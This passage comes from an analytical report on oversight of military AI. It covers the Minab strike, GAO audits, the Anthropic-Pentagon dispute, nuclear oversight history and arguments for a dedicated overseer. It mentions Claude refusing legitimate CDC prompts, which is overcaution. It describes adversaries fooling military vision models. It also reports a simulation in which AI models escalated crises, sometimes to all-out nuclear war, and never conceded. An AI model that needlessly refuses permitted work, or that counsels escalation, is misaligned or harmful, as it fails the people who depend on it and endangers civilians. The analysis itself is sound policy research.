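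Palantir has since added a tool that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. The Pentagon could have asked for a similar tool before the war. A realistic test, such as giving staff a target with an old military label and recent pictures of a playground, might have shown the need for one. It is less clear that a civilian-harm review would have saved the school, because the reviewers might have seen the same outdated record.

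UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks when it carried out the strike, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Their report isn't binding, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### Auditors and legislators

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate how officials buy and govern AI, but can't make them change anything. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness*, which reviews how the Pentagon's chief AI office governs and buys AI, is a typical report. It is public, with redactions, and makes recommendations that the office then agrees or declines to carry out. By law, the defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though he has to tell Congress.

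GAO is more independent because it is outside the Pentagon, but it too can only make recommendations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished. A council meant to solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

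Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. KJZZ reports that six of the ten project officials GAO surveyed had identified risks in using their AI in operations. Identifying risks could be a sign of careful work, since every serious project has them, but most of the posts meant to help manage them are vacant. In a separate review of weapons testing, GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

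Congress can turn such recommendations into law or withhold money until the Pentagon complies. Individual members can do much less. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped select the school and whether a person had verified the target, but by late March they had received no official explanation. Congress had told the test office to report on the effects of its cuts within 60 days of a spending law, but the office had not done so by May.

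Officials may pay little attention even to the reports they send on time. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has described using AI to draft a report in five hours instead of 200. Many of these reports are probably routine, but writing one is among the few occasions when officials have to look closely at their own programme.

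Britain's Ministry of Defence has senior officers for responsible AI, who described its policy and progress in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). This gives the public a regular source of information and named officials who are responsible for the work, but the ministry is still reporting on itself. GAO's audits are a stronger check in that respect because they come from outside the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon can ignore them.

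### What secrecy hides

A company's customers can often discover that its AI is wrong. Sullivan points out that a judge notices if a chatbot invents a court case. Few outsiders can check a military target, and even the armed forces may not know who was in a building. Sullivan adds that classification keeps performance data from independent researchers, and that the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court, can keep the data from coming out in a lawsuit. The January strategy also has secret annexes.

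Secrecy can also hinder people who have security clearances. GAO found that the test office had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for staff to oversee classified programmes. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

In 2026 the test office removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is plausible for new reports, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined. It is less convincing for old reports, which any competent foreign intelligence service will already have copied. The law also requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress.

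The Pentagon admits that it classifies some information incorrectly. In October its deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of AI to manage classification, and blamed outdated procedures for delaying the release of important information and eroding public trust. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the official reference for all of the department's original classification decisions (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*), so AI would help determine what outsiders can learn about military AI.

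Officials involved in the Minab investigation say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told colleagues they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a House provision that would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and in October it was still saying the investigation was under way.

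## Can a company limit how its AI is used in war?

A company can refuse to sell AI for war or set conditions on its use. Anthropic's conditions were that the Pentagon not use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and the courts are still deciding whether the designation was lawful.

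### From contract to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under terms that included both limits from the start. The fullest account of what went wrong is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and gave it one of the July 2025 AI contracts. Military customers already had looser terms than the public, which let them use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

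The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, were exchanging draft wording by email.

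Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, because the government would have little reason to force a company to supply something essential if it thought the company was too dangerous to buy from.

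Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

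### Two laws and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
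| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, the Pentagon's case relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government produced no evidence that the company could do this, and its lawyers dropped the claim. They argued instead that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic not to hide something in a future model. Lin found no basis for believing that it would, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

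The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Its September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

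Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Under the majority's broad reading, the Pentagon could call almost any commercial model manipulated, because developers train nearly all of them to refuse some requests. It would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary and that milder measures wouldn't work.

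The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision, presumably meaning Lin's reading of the narrower law, because the two courts disagree on free speech. In the majority opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges point out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work. Lin replies, in effect, that the contract limits were also years old, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. The timing can't show whether the refusal or the criticism led to the punishment, because that statement was both Anthropic's final refusal and its public criticism.

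For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Other agencies can still buy it, and contractors can use it elsewhere. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

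### Who should decide?

The Pentagon holds that elected officials, acting under the law, should decide how the armed forces fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. Unlike a president, Amodei can't be voted out. On practical grounds, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

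As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said to him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If that is what they proposed, the Pentagon was right to reject it, because it should not have to call a supplier during a missile attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei said publicly that the government makes military decisions.

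Anthropic holds that a company knows where its models are unreliable and may decline to sell them for those uses. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. The company has evidence for this engineering claim, the Pentagon can run its own tests, and the claim should weaken as models improve.

He also said AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but this argument is mostly about what the law should forbid, and an AI company has no special authority on that. It can still decline to take part, as any business can.

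Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The accusation seems unfair, because other companies could supply a comparable model and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one of them. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. The courts have therefore been deciding what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. They haven't had to decide whether it can force a company to sell, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

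### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks just as the Pentagon was cutting off Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company says the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

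The contract is looser than that list suggests. It allows "all lawful purposes", and Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that the weapons limit applies only where law or policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 can allow a weapon to find its own targets after launch, so on weapons OpenAI may have obtained little more than a promise that the Pentagon will follow its own policy. The surveillance terms look stronger because, according to CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces Safety-First AI Pact with US Department of War* (2026), intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate contract.

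Google's terms are known mainly from a BBC report, which Dennis (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*, summarises.

| | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's contract | The model can't direct them where law or policy requires human control | Forbidden |
| Google's contract | Forbidden, including target selection, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control" | Forbidden, possibly with the same exception |

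The reported wording doesn't specify who judges whether oversight is "appropriate". If the Pentagon does, the clause forbids very little. Andreas Kirsch, one of several researchers who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for classified settings. Google says it reviews public sector contracts through a consistent process.

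These terms help explain why the Pentagon could sign with OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses even if they were lawful. The weapons clauses in the OpenAI and Google contracts allow any use the government considers lawful and properly supervised.

### What a supplier can see and stop

Once a model is on a classified network, the company that made it has to rely on the customer to follow its usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring software can't block anything. The company also can't alter the delivered model or switch it off, so it can only decline to supply the next one.

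A supplier may still learn something from other contractors about whether the Pentagon is keeping its word, but asking them is risky. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for distrust.

OpenAI has somewhat more control because its models run only in the cloud, according to AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI signs guardrailed AI deployment agreement with U.S. Department of War*. The Pentagon can't install one on a drone that has to work without a radio link. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon. SQ Magazine reports that OpenAI also says it can end the contract if the government breaks it. To do that, the company would have to discover the breach and be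 willing to lose the customer. If it sued, the state secrets privilege might keep the evidence out of court.

Refusals trained into the model, by contrast, work even when nobody is monitoring how it is used. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court in Washington called trained refusals manipulation, so they are now the riskiest limit for a supplier to include, even though they are the easiest to enforce.

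Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the bombing of the school in Minab. If people approved the strike, as officials say, it was not autonomous warfare in the contract's sense.

### Competition and public rules

At the February meeting Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some uses, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's model.

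A company's refusal carries more weight when its model is hard to replace. Within weeks of the ban, the government was discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company, and the NSA reportedly began using it. Companies would also have more leverage if they all insisted on the same limits. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. That would discourage companies from competing to be the least restrictive, but the shared limit on weapons would be OpenAI's looser clause.

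Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions. A company growing as fast as Anthropic could probably survive such a loss, but a startup whose main customer is the Pentagon could not. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The warning is plausible, but the designation hasn't ended all company limits, since OpenAI restated its own in July.

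Contracts have some advantages over laws. A company can write a contract in weeks and base it on what its engineers know about a particular model. But each contract covers only one supplier's products, the public rarely sees the full text, and the two parties can change it without telling anyone. Such a contract would not apply to a model that the Pentagon trained itself. A statute limiting autonomous weapons or surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

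The Pentagon's own principle that elected government and the law should set the limits also depends on such laws. Allowing "any lawful use" prevents dangerous uses only if the law specifically prohibits them, and many of the current limits on autonomous weapons are only Pentagon policy. OpenAI now says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. In a statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it says companies should help inform these decisions, "not make them alone". Congress could require companies to give military testers their evidence of where a model fails, and require the Pentagon to justify any decision to use the model in those situations anyway.

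## What happened when civilian and military nuclear oversight were separated?

Since 1975, an independent agency has regulated commercial reactors in the United States, while the department that makes nuclear weapons has largely supervised its own plants. Those plants left contamination that requires an enormous clean-up. The separation may not have caused this, because much of the damage dates from before 1975, when one agency was responsible for both civilian and military nuclear technology.

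### Three laws

Congress opened the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* by admitting that nobody could yet tell how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society. The Act moved the bomb programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five civilian members and took over in January 1947. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that "civilian control" meant a civilian agency would manage both military and peaceful work. The agency did not need anyone outside it to approve what it did.

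The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could set and enforce whatever safety standards it thought necessary. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history (Offenhauer, 2009), calls this self-regulation and traces it to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders had managed their own nuclear safety. The AEC also had a strong reason to put production first, since 70% of its spending in its first 15 years was on developing weapons.

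The Atomic Energy Commission got good advice but was free to ignore it. In 1948 a safety panel warned that the commission's methods of disposing of waste, in tanks, in burial grounds and at sea, would present "the gravest of problems" if they continued for decades.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors and required a licence for each commercial plant. It gave the AEC the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. NRC's *History* describes how difficult it was for regulators to protect the public without holding back a new industry. Congress did not require licences for weapons plants, which the government owned.

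The licence made a large difference over time. AEC staff needed to know what counted as safe before they could grant or refuse one, so they wrote standards and published them for comment. They hired more reviewers as applications increased. The public could request hearings, and courts could review licensing decisions. By the early 1970s, opponents of nuclear power were using the hearings to delay plants and raise their costs, which is a fair argument against giving a weapons programme the same procedure.

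On the weapons side, AEC staff wrote safety orders into contracts and could change these orders without telling the public. Offenhauer found that contractors tended to treat the orders as "goals" to meet over time. The AEC had too few qualified inspectors and depended on the same contractors for its bombs, so it was reluctant to punish them. Its reactor safety committee also accepted early military reactors without the containment structures that it later wanted around commercial ones.

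By the 1970s, critics saw a conflict of interest in the AEC's two jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power. Senator Abraham Ribicoff said it was hard to determine "where the commission ends and the industry begins". President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies replaced the AEC in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated commercial plants and had no duty to promote them. The other agency, which became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, made nuclear weapons and supervised the safety of the plants that made them.

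Congress therefore resolved the conflict of interest for power companies but not for weapons. The clearest harm from the separation itself was that the weapons plants lost some outside expertise. The reactor safety committee had reviewed military reactors at Hanford and Savannah River as well as commercial ones, but after it moved to the NRC it dealt almost entirely with commercial plants.

### Hanford and Rocky Flats

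The nine reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, produced 64 metric tons of plutonium for bombs over 40 years. About 56 million gallons of radioactive waste went into 177 underground tanks, and tank storage was one of the methods the 1948 panel had warned about. Cary calls Hanford the most contaminated site in the Western Hemisphere in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*.

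Hanford's clean-up has had stronger outside oversight than its plutonium production did. The Energy Department has agreed to legally binding standards and deadlines with the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency. For more than 30 years, local groups also nominated their own representatives to an advisory board. But in August 2026, the department announced that the federal government would choose the members itself and cut the board from as many as 70 people, including alternates, to 20.

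Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear bombs, had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant with a search warrant. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors don't need a warrant to enter a commercial reactor. Rockwell, the contractor that ran Rocky Flats, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

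By the time a new safety board started work in 1989, the Energy Department had shut down all its major weapons production facilities for safety reasons. Supporters of self-regulation had argued that outside safety rules would slow production. Lax oversight may have saved time in the 1950s, but it eventually led to the shutdowns.

The cost of nuclear clean-up is still growing. According to GAO figures in Legis1, the federal government's environmental liabilities have reached $667.3 billion. The Energy Department accounts for more than 80% of that, or over $530 billion. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) puts the most expensive single clean-up activity at $177 billion. The combined cost of such long-running activities has risen by about $75 billion since GAO's 2022 report, according to ANS's *DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says*. The department's clean-up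 office has a budget of about $8.5 billion a year, and at that rate spending $530 billion would take more than 60 years. E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE* reports that the office has 856 federal staff, although it had said it needed more than 1,500.

These sums are a poor measure of bad oversight because they combine the unavoidable cost of making plutonium with the added cost of making it carelessly. Making plutonium creates highly radioactive waste however careful the operators are, and a strict regulator would have made the government pay for better storage earlier.

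### A board that can't give orders

The 1986 accident at the Soviet Chernobyl reactor alarmed the American public about nuclear safety. More revelations about the weapons plants were also coming out, and the end of the Cold War made secrecy harder to justify. In 1991 GAO, which had long called for independent oversight, described the plants as among the most potentially dangerous industrial operations in the world.

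Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988. Legislators mostly agreed that a safety body was necessary but argued about how much power it should have. Some feared that a full regulator would cause so much delay and expense that it would amount to "unilateral disarmament", the same phrase the Pentagon's AI chief now uses about calls for a slowdown. Congress settled on a five-member expert advisory board.

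The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can investigate, issue subpoenas, hold public hearings and require reports from the Energy Department. It can make formal recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer but may reject. It can't license a plant, fine a contractor or stop dangerous work. It doesn't oversee weapon design, but the law entitles it to any weapons information it needs to oversee the plants.

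Although the DNFSB can only advise, Offenhauer found that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation it made in its first two decades. The board told Congress in the 1990s that legislators had been right, for national security reasons, to make it an adviser. But the department later rejected a 2019 recommendation about the safety of its tritium plants at Savannah River, and the board could only ask for annual progress reports.

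As an adviser, the DNFSB also needs the department's cooperation more than a regulator would. A regulator can withhold a licence until it gets an answer, but the DNFSB can only complain to Congress, as it did in two disputes over access.

The first began in May 2018, when the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the board's staff had trouble getting information about a worker's complaint and the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. Officials said they were not changing their approach to safety. Congress then amended the law to limit the secretary's power to refuse the staff access and to confirm that the board could see internal drafts. The two agencies signed a memorandum on access in 2022, and in July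 2025 the DNFSB (2025) reported no denials of access in the previous six months.

The second dispute continues. In a memo of 10 March 2026, two senior Energy Department officials told field offices not to give the board draft standards, and to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority. They argued that the board only advises, that it may review only standards already in force, and that the president and the secretary need to protect their internal deliberations.

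Officials have some reason to want privacy while they are still deciding. But in its April reply, the DNFSB (2026) pointed out that the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, and that Congress had already rejected much the same position after the 2018 order. The board seems to have the better legal argument, but it has not received the documents.

In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2026) told Congress that its access problems were the most significant in its history and listed eight explicit denials in six months. It could not complete a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, where a faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. The Department of Energy had stopped helping with the review while it considered whether the board had authority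 to review the testers. In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still couldn't get full access to the department's Nevada site.

The board also had only one member by July, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*, and some department officials have cited its lack of a quorum as the reason they haven't responded to requests. Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) blames the White House for not nominating more members. A president can therefore weaken the board by leaving its seats empty, without changing its powers.

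Meanwhile, the department is rewriting its rules. In August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives and cancelled four. It says it is replacing attention to procedure with accountability for results. A November letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website asks the department's inspector general whether contractors drafted any of the changes to rules they must follow.

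The commercial regulator's rules are changing too. According to another letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, the NRC is revising 47 regulations under an executive order. One proposal would drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which the Energy Department has also considered dropping from its own rules. Independence hasn't kept the NRC's rules strict, but the NRC did publish its proposal in July, so anyone could read it and object. The DNFSB was still waiting that month for the department's drafts, which it had asked to receive by December 2025.

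### Why naval reactors did better

The Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, is evidence that military bodies can supervise themselves. It has largely policed itself since Admiral Hyman Rickover built it up in the 1950s. By the Navy's account, none of its reactors has ever had an accident that harmed people or the environment.

| | Commercial reactors | Weapons plants | Naval reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
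| Who operates them? | Power companies | Contractors | Navy crews |
| Who oversees safety? | The NRC | The Energy Department, with advice from the DNFSB | Naval Reactors |
| Can that overseer stop work? | Yes | The department can, but the DNFSB can't | Yes |
| Does the public get a say? | Yes, through hearings and comments | Sometimes, at DNFSB hearings | Very little |

Military discipline alone doesn't explain the difference. The Army had a smaller reactor programme, and an accident at its SL-1 reactor in Idaho killed three servicemen in January 1961.

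Offenhauer attributes the naval programme's rigour to close direction of contractors, thorough training and strict adherence to standards that the equipment's designers helped to write. AEC regulators later followed the Navy's example when they wrote standards for commercial plants. Weapons contractors, by contrast, worked largely to their own standards. Rickover also ran the programme for more than 30 years, and his successors serve eight-year terms, so a director can't easily leave a problem for the next one.

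Incentives probably mattered at least as much. A submarine can't fight if its reactor fails, its crew lives close to the reactor, and one bad accident could close foreign ports to the whole nuclear fleet. Safety was therefore part of the Navy's mission. Hanford, however, could meet its plutonium targets while its waste tanks leaked, which mostly harmed workers and neighbours, often years later.

The naval record also has weaknesses as evidence, because much of it comes from the Navy and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) reports that the programme faces $6.5 billion in clean-up costs at sites the Energy Department owns, a little over 1% of the department's total. That small share may reflect the type of work rather than the quality of oversight, since running reactors is much cleaner than extracting plutonium from their fuel.

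### What carries over to AI

Civilian control was not enough to make nuclear oversight independent. The Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency, but it put production first for decades because production was its main job. A civilian office that both bought and approved military AI would face similar pressure.

The nuclear record also suggests that an overseer needs sole authority over some decision, such as whether to grant a license. Licensing forced the Atomic Energy Commission to define safety and gave outsiders a chance to object, whereas the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had influence only while energy secretaries chose to listen. The officials who approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 have that kind of authority, but they work for the Pentagon.

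Naval Reactors shows that internal oversight can work when the people who cut corners would suffer from a failure. That may be true of AI that keeps a drone in the air, but AI that recommends targets is more like Hanford, because people in another country bear the consequences of its mistakes.

The comparison can't show how much safer the weapons plants would have been under the NRC, because they did dirtier work than power stations, many of them were older, and they were producing for an arms race with the Soviet Union. NRC oversight also didn't prevent the partial meltdown of a commercial reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, four years after the agency opened.

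Software also fails differently from a nuclear plant. Inspectors can measure plutonium in the soil decades later, but the only trace of a wrong recommendation may be a log entry that someone can delete or classify. A flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, rather than confined to one site like contamination from a leaking tank. Engineers can correct every copy within days, though, and there is no comparable fix for Hanford's tanks. Inspectors also have years to get to know a plant, because it changes little, whereas the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

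Political pressure may also be weaker, because the families in Minab can't vote in American elections. Hanford's neighbours could vote, sue and lobby Congress, and residents and workers helped bring about the reforms of the late 1980s.

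## Why might military AI need its own overseer?

Armed forces could have separate rules for AI, a separate overseer, or both. Separate rules would set standards that commercial AI doesn't have to meet, while a separate overseer would be an organisation whose only job was to check military AI. Writers who think military AI is special mostly ask for separate rules. Sullivan, the West Point law professor, wants distinct governance and stronger review before use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls for new regulations for weapons that rely on modern AI, but neither it nor Sullivan proposes a new national agency.

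The main objection to a separate overseer is the risk of regulatory capture, where an overseer starts to serve the body it is supposed to check. An agency that dealt only with the armed forces would be especially vulnerable to this.

### Harm that the law allows

Civilian product law tries to prevent harm, but a missile that kills enemy soldiers has worked as intended, and the law of armed conflict permits even some civilian deaths. A regulator used to judging whether products are safe would be applying the wrong standard to weapons.

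This argument is reconstructed from two sources, each of which supplies part of it. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cheverton (2025) points out that the law of armed conflict, not domestic legislation, governs AI in military operations. Sullivan says military AI governance can't simply copy civilian approaches.

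Sullivan's best example is Gaza, where AI programs called Lavender and Habsora helped Israeli forces go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Outsiders don't know how accurate the programs were, but his point holds even if every target was lawful, because lawyers judge civilian harm one strike at a time. Suppose each strike will probably kill one civilian, and the military gain is large enough to justify that. A thousand such strikes would kill about a thousand civilians, yet each strike would be legal, and a lawyer reviewing one of them would have no reason to add up the total.

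One objection is that armed forces already have their own body of law and don't need another. Much military AI also isn't meant to hurt anyone, and civilian standards would suit a program that drafts memos. Sullivan replies that the law of armed conflict should shape a system's design too, before any commander approves a strike. That is a good reason for design rules on targeting software, but not for putting every military chatbot under a special regime.

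### Secret systems

Inspectors need security clearance to test a secret system. Sullivan complains that secrecy blocks independent evaluation but doesn't argue for a separate body of cleared inspectors, so the rest of this argument is also a reconstruction. A commercial regulator would have few cleared staff and little secure office space. Its inspectors might carry secrets between a classified network and a company's laboratory. A dedicated agency could clear all its staff and keep them away from commercial work.

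But governments give security clearances to individuals, who can work for many kinds of agency. GAO examines both weapons programmes and civilian ones, and a general AI regulator could have a division of cleared staff.

Inspectors with clearance also need to know what to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can show as conclusively that an AI model is safe. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, want AI researchers to lead the search for better methods. An overseer cut off from civilian research might be slow to learn of those methods.

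### Opponents who try to deceive it

An army's AI can fail by accident, as a hospital's can, but it also has to work while an enemy is trying to make it fail. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list vulnerability to such attacks among the problems that current testing misses. They also warn that AI can do badly in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. They don't use either point to argue for a separate overseer, but together the points suggest that ordinary tests may not be enough. If a model recognises 99% of tanks in a test, an enemy who discovers what is different about the other 1% can paint all its tanks that way.

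Civilian AI has opponents too, such as fraudsters and spammers, and civilian researchers know a great deal about their methods. But a bank can learn from thousands of small frauds, while an army may not see an enemy's best trick until a war starts. The army also can't safely publish the weaknesses it finds. Military tests therefore need people who play the enemy, and some results must stay secret.

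Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that governments agree on common standards and then test their own weapons with their own staff. This would protect secrets, but if those staff worked for the defence ministry, the ministry would be judging its own purchases.

### Advice in a simulated crisis

Officers may also ask AI models whether to threaten or attack another country. People testing a commercial chatbot have little reason to check how it answers such questions. Several research groups have studied this kind of advice in simulations.

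In *AI Arms and Influence*, one of the most elaborate simulation studies, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they would do. Each then chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. The game sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

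By Payne's count, 95% of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76% reached threats of larger, strategic strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less severe choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

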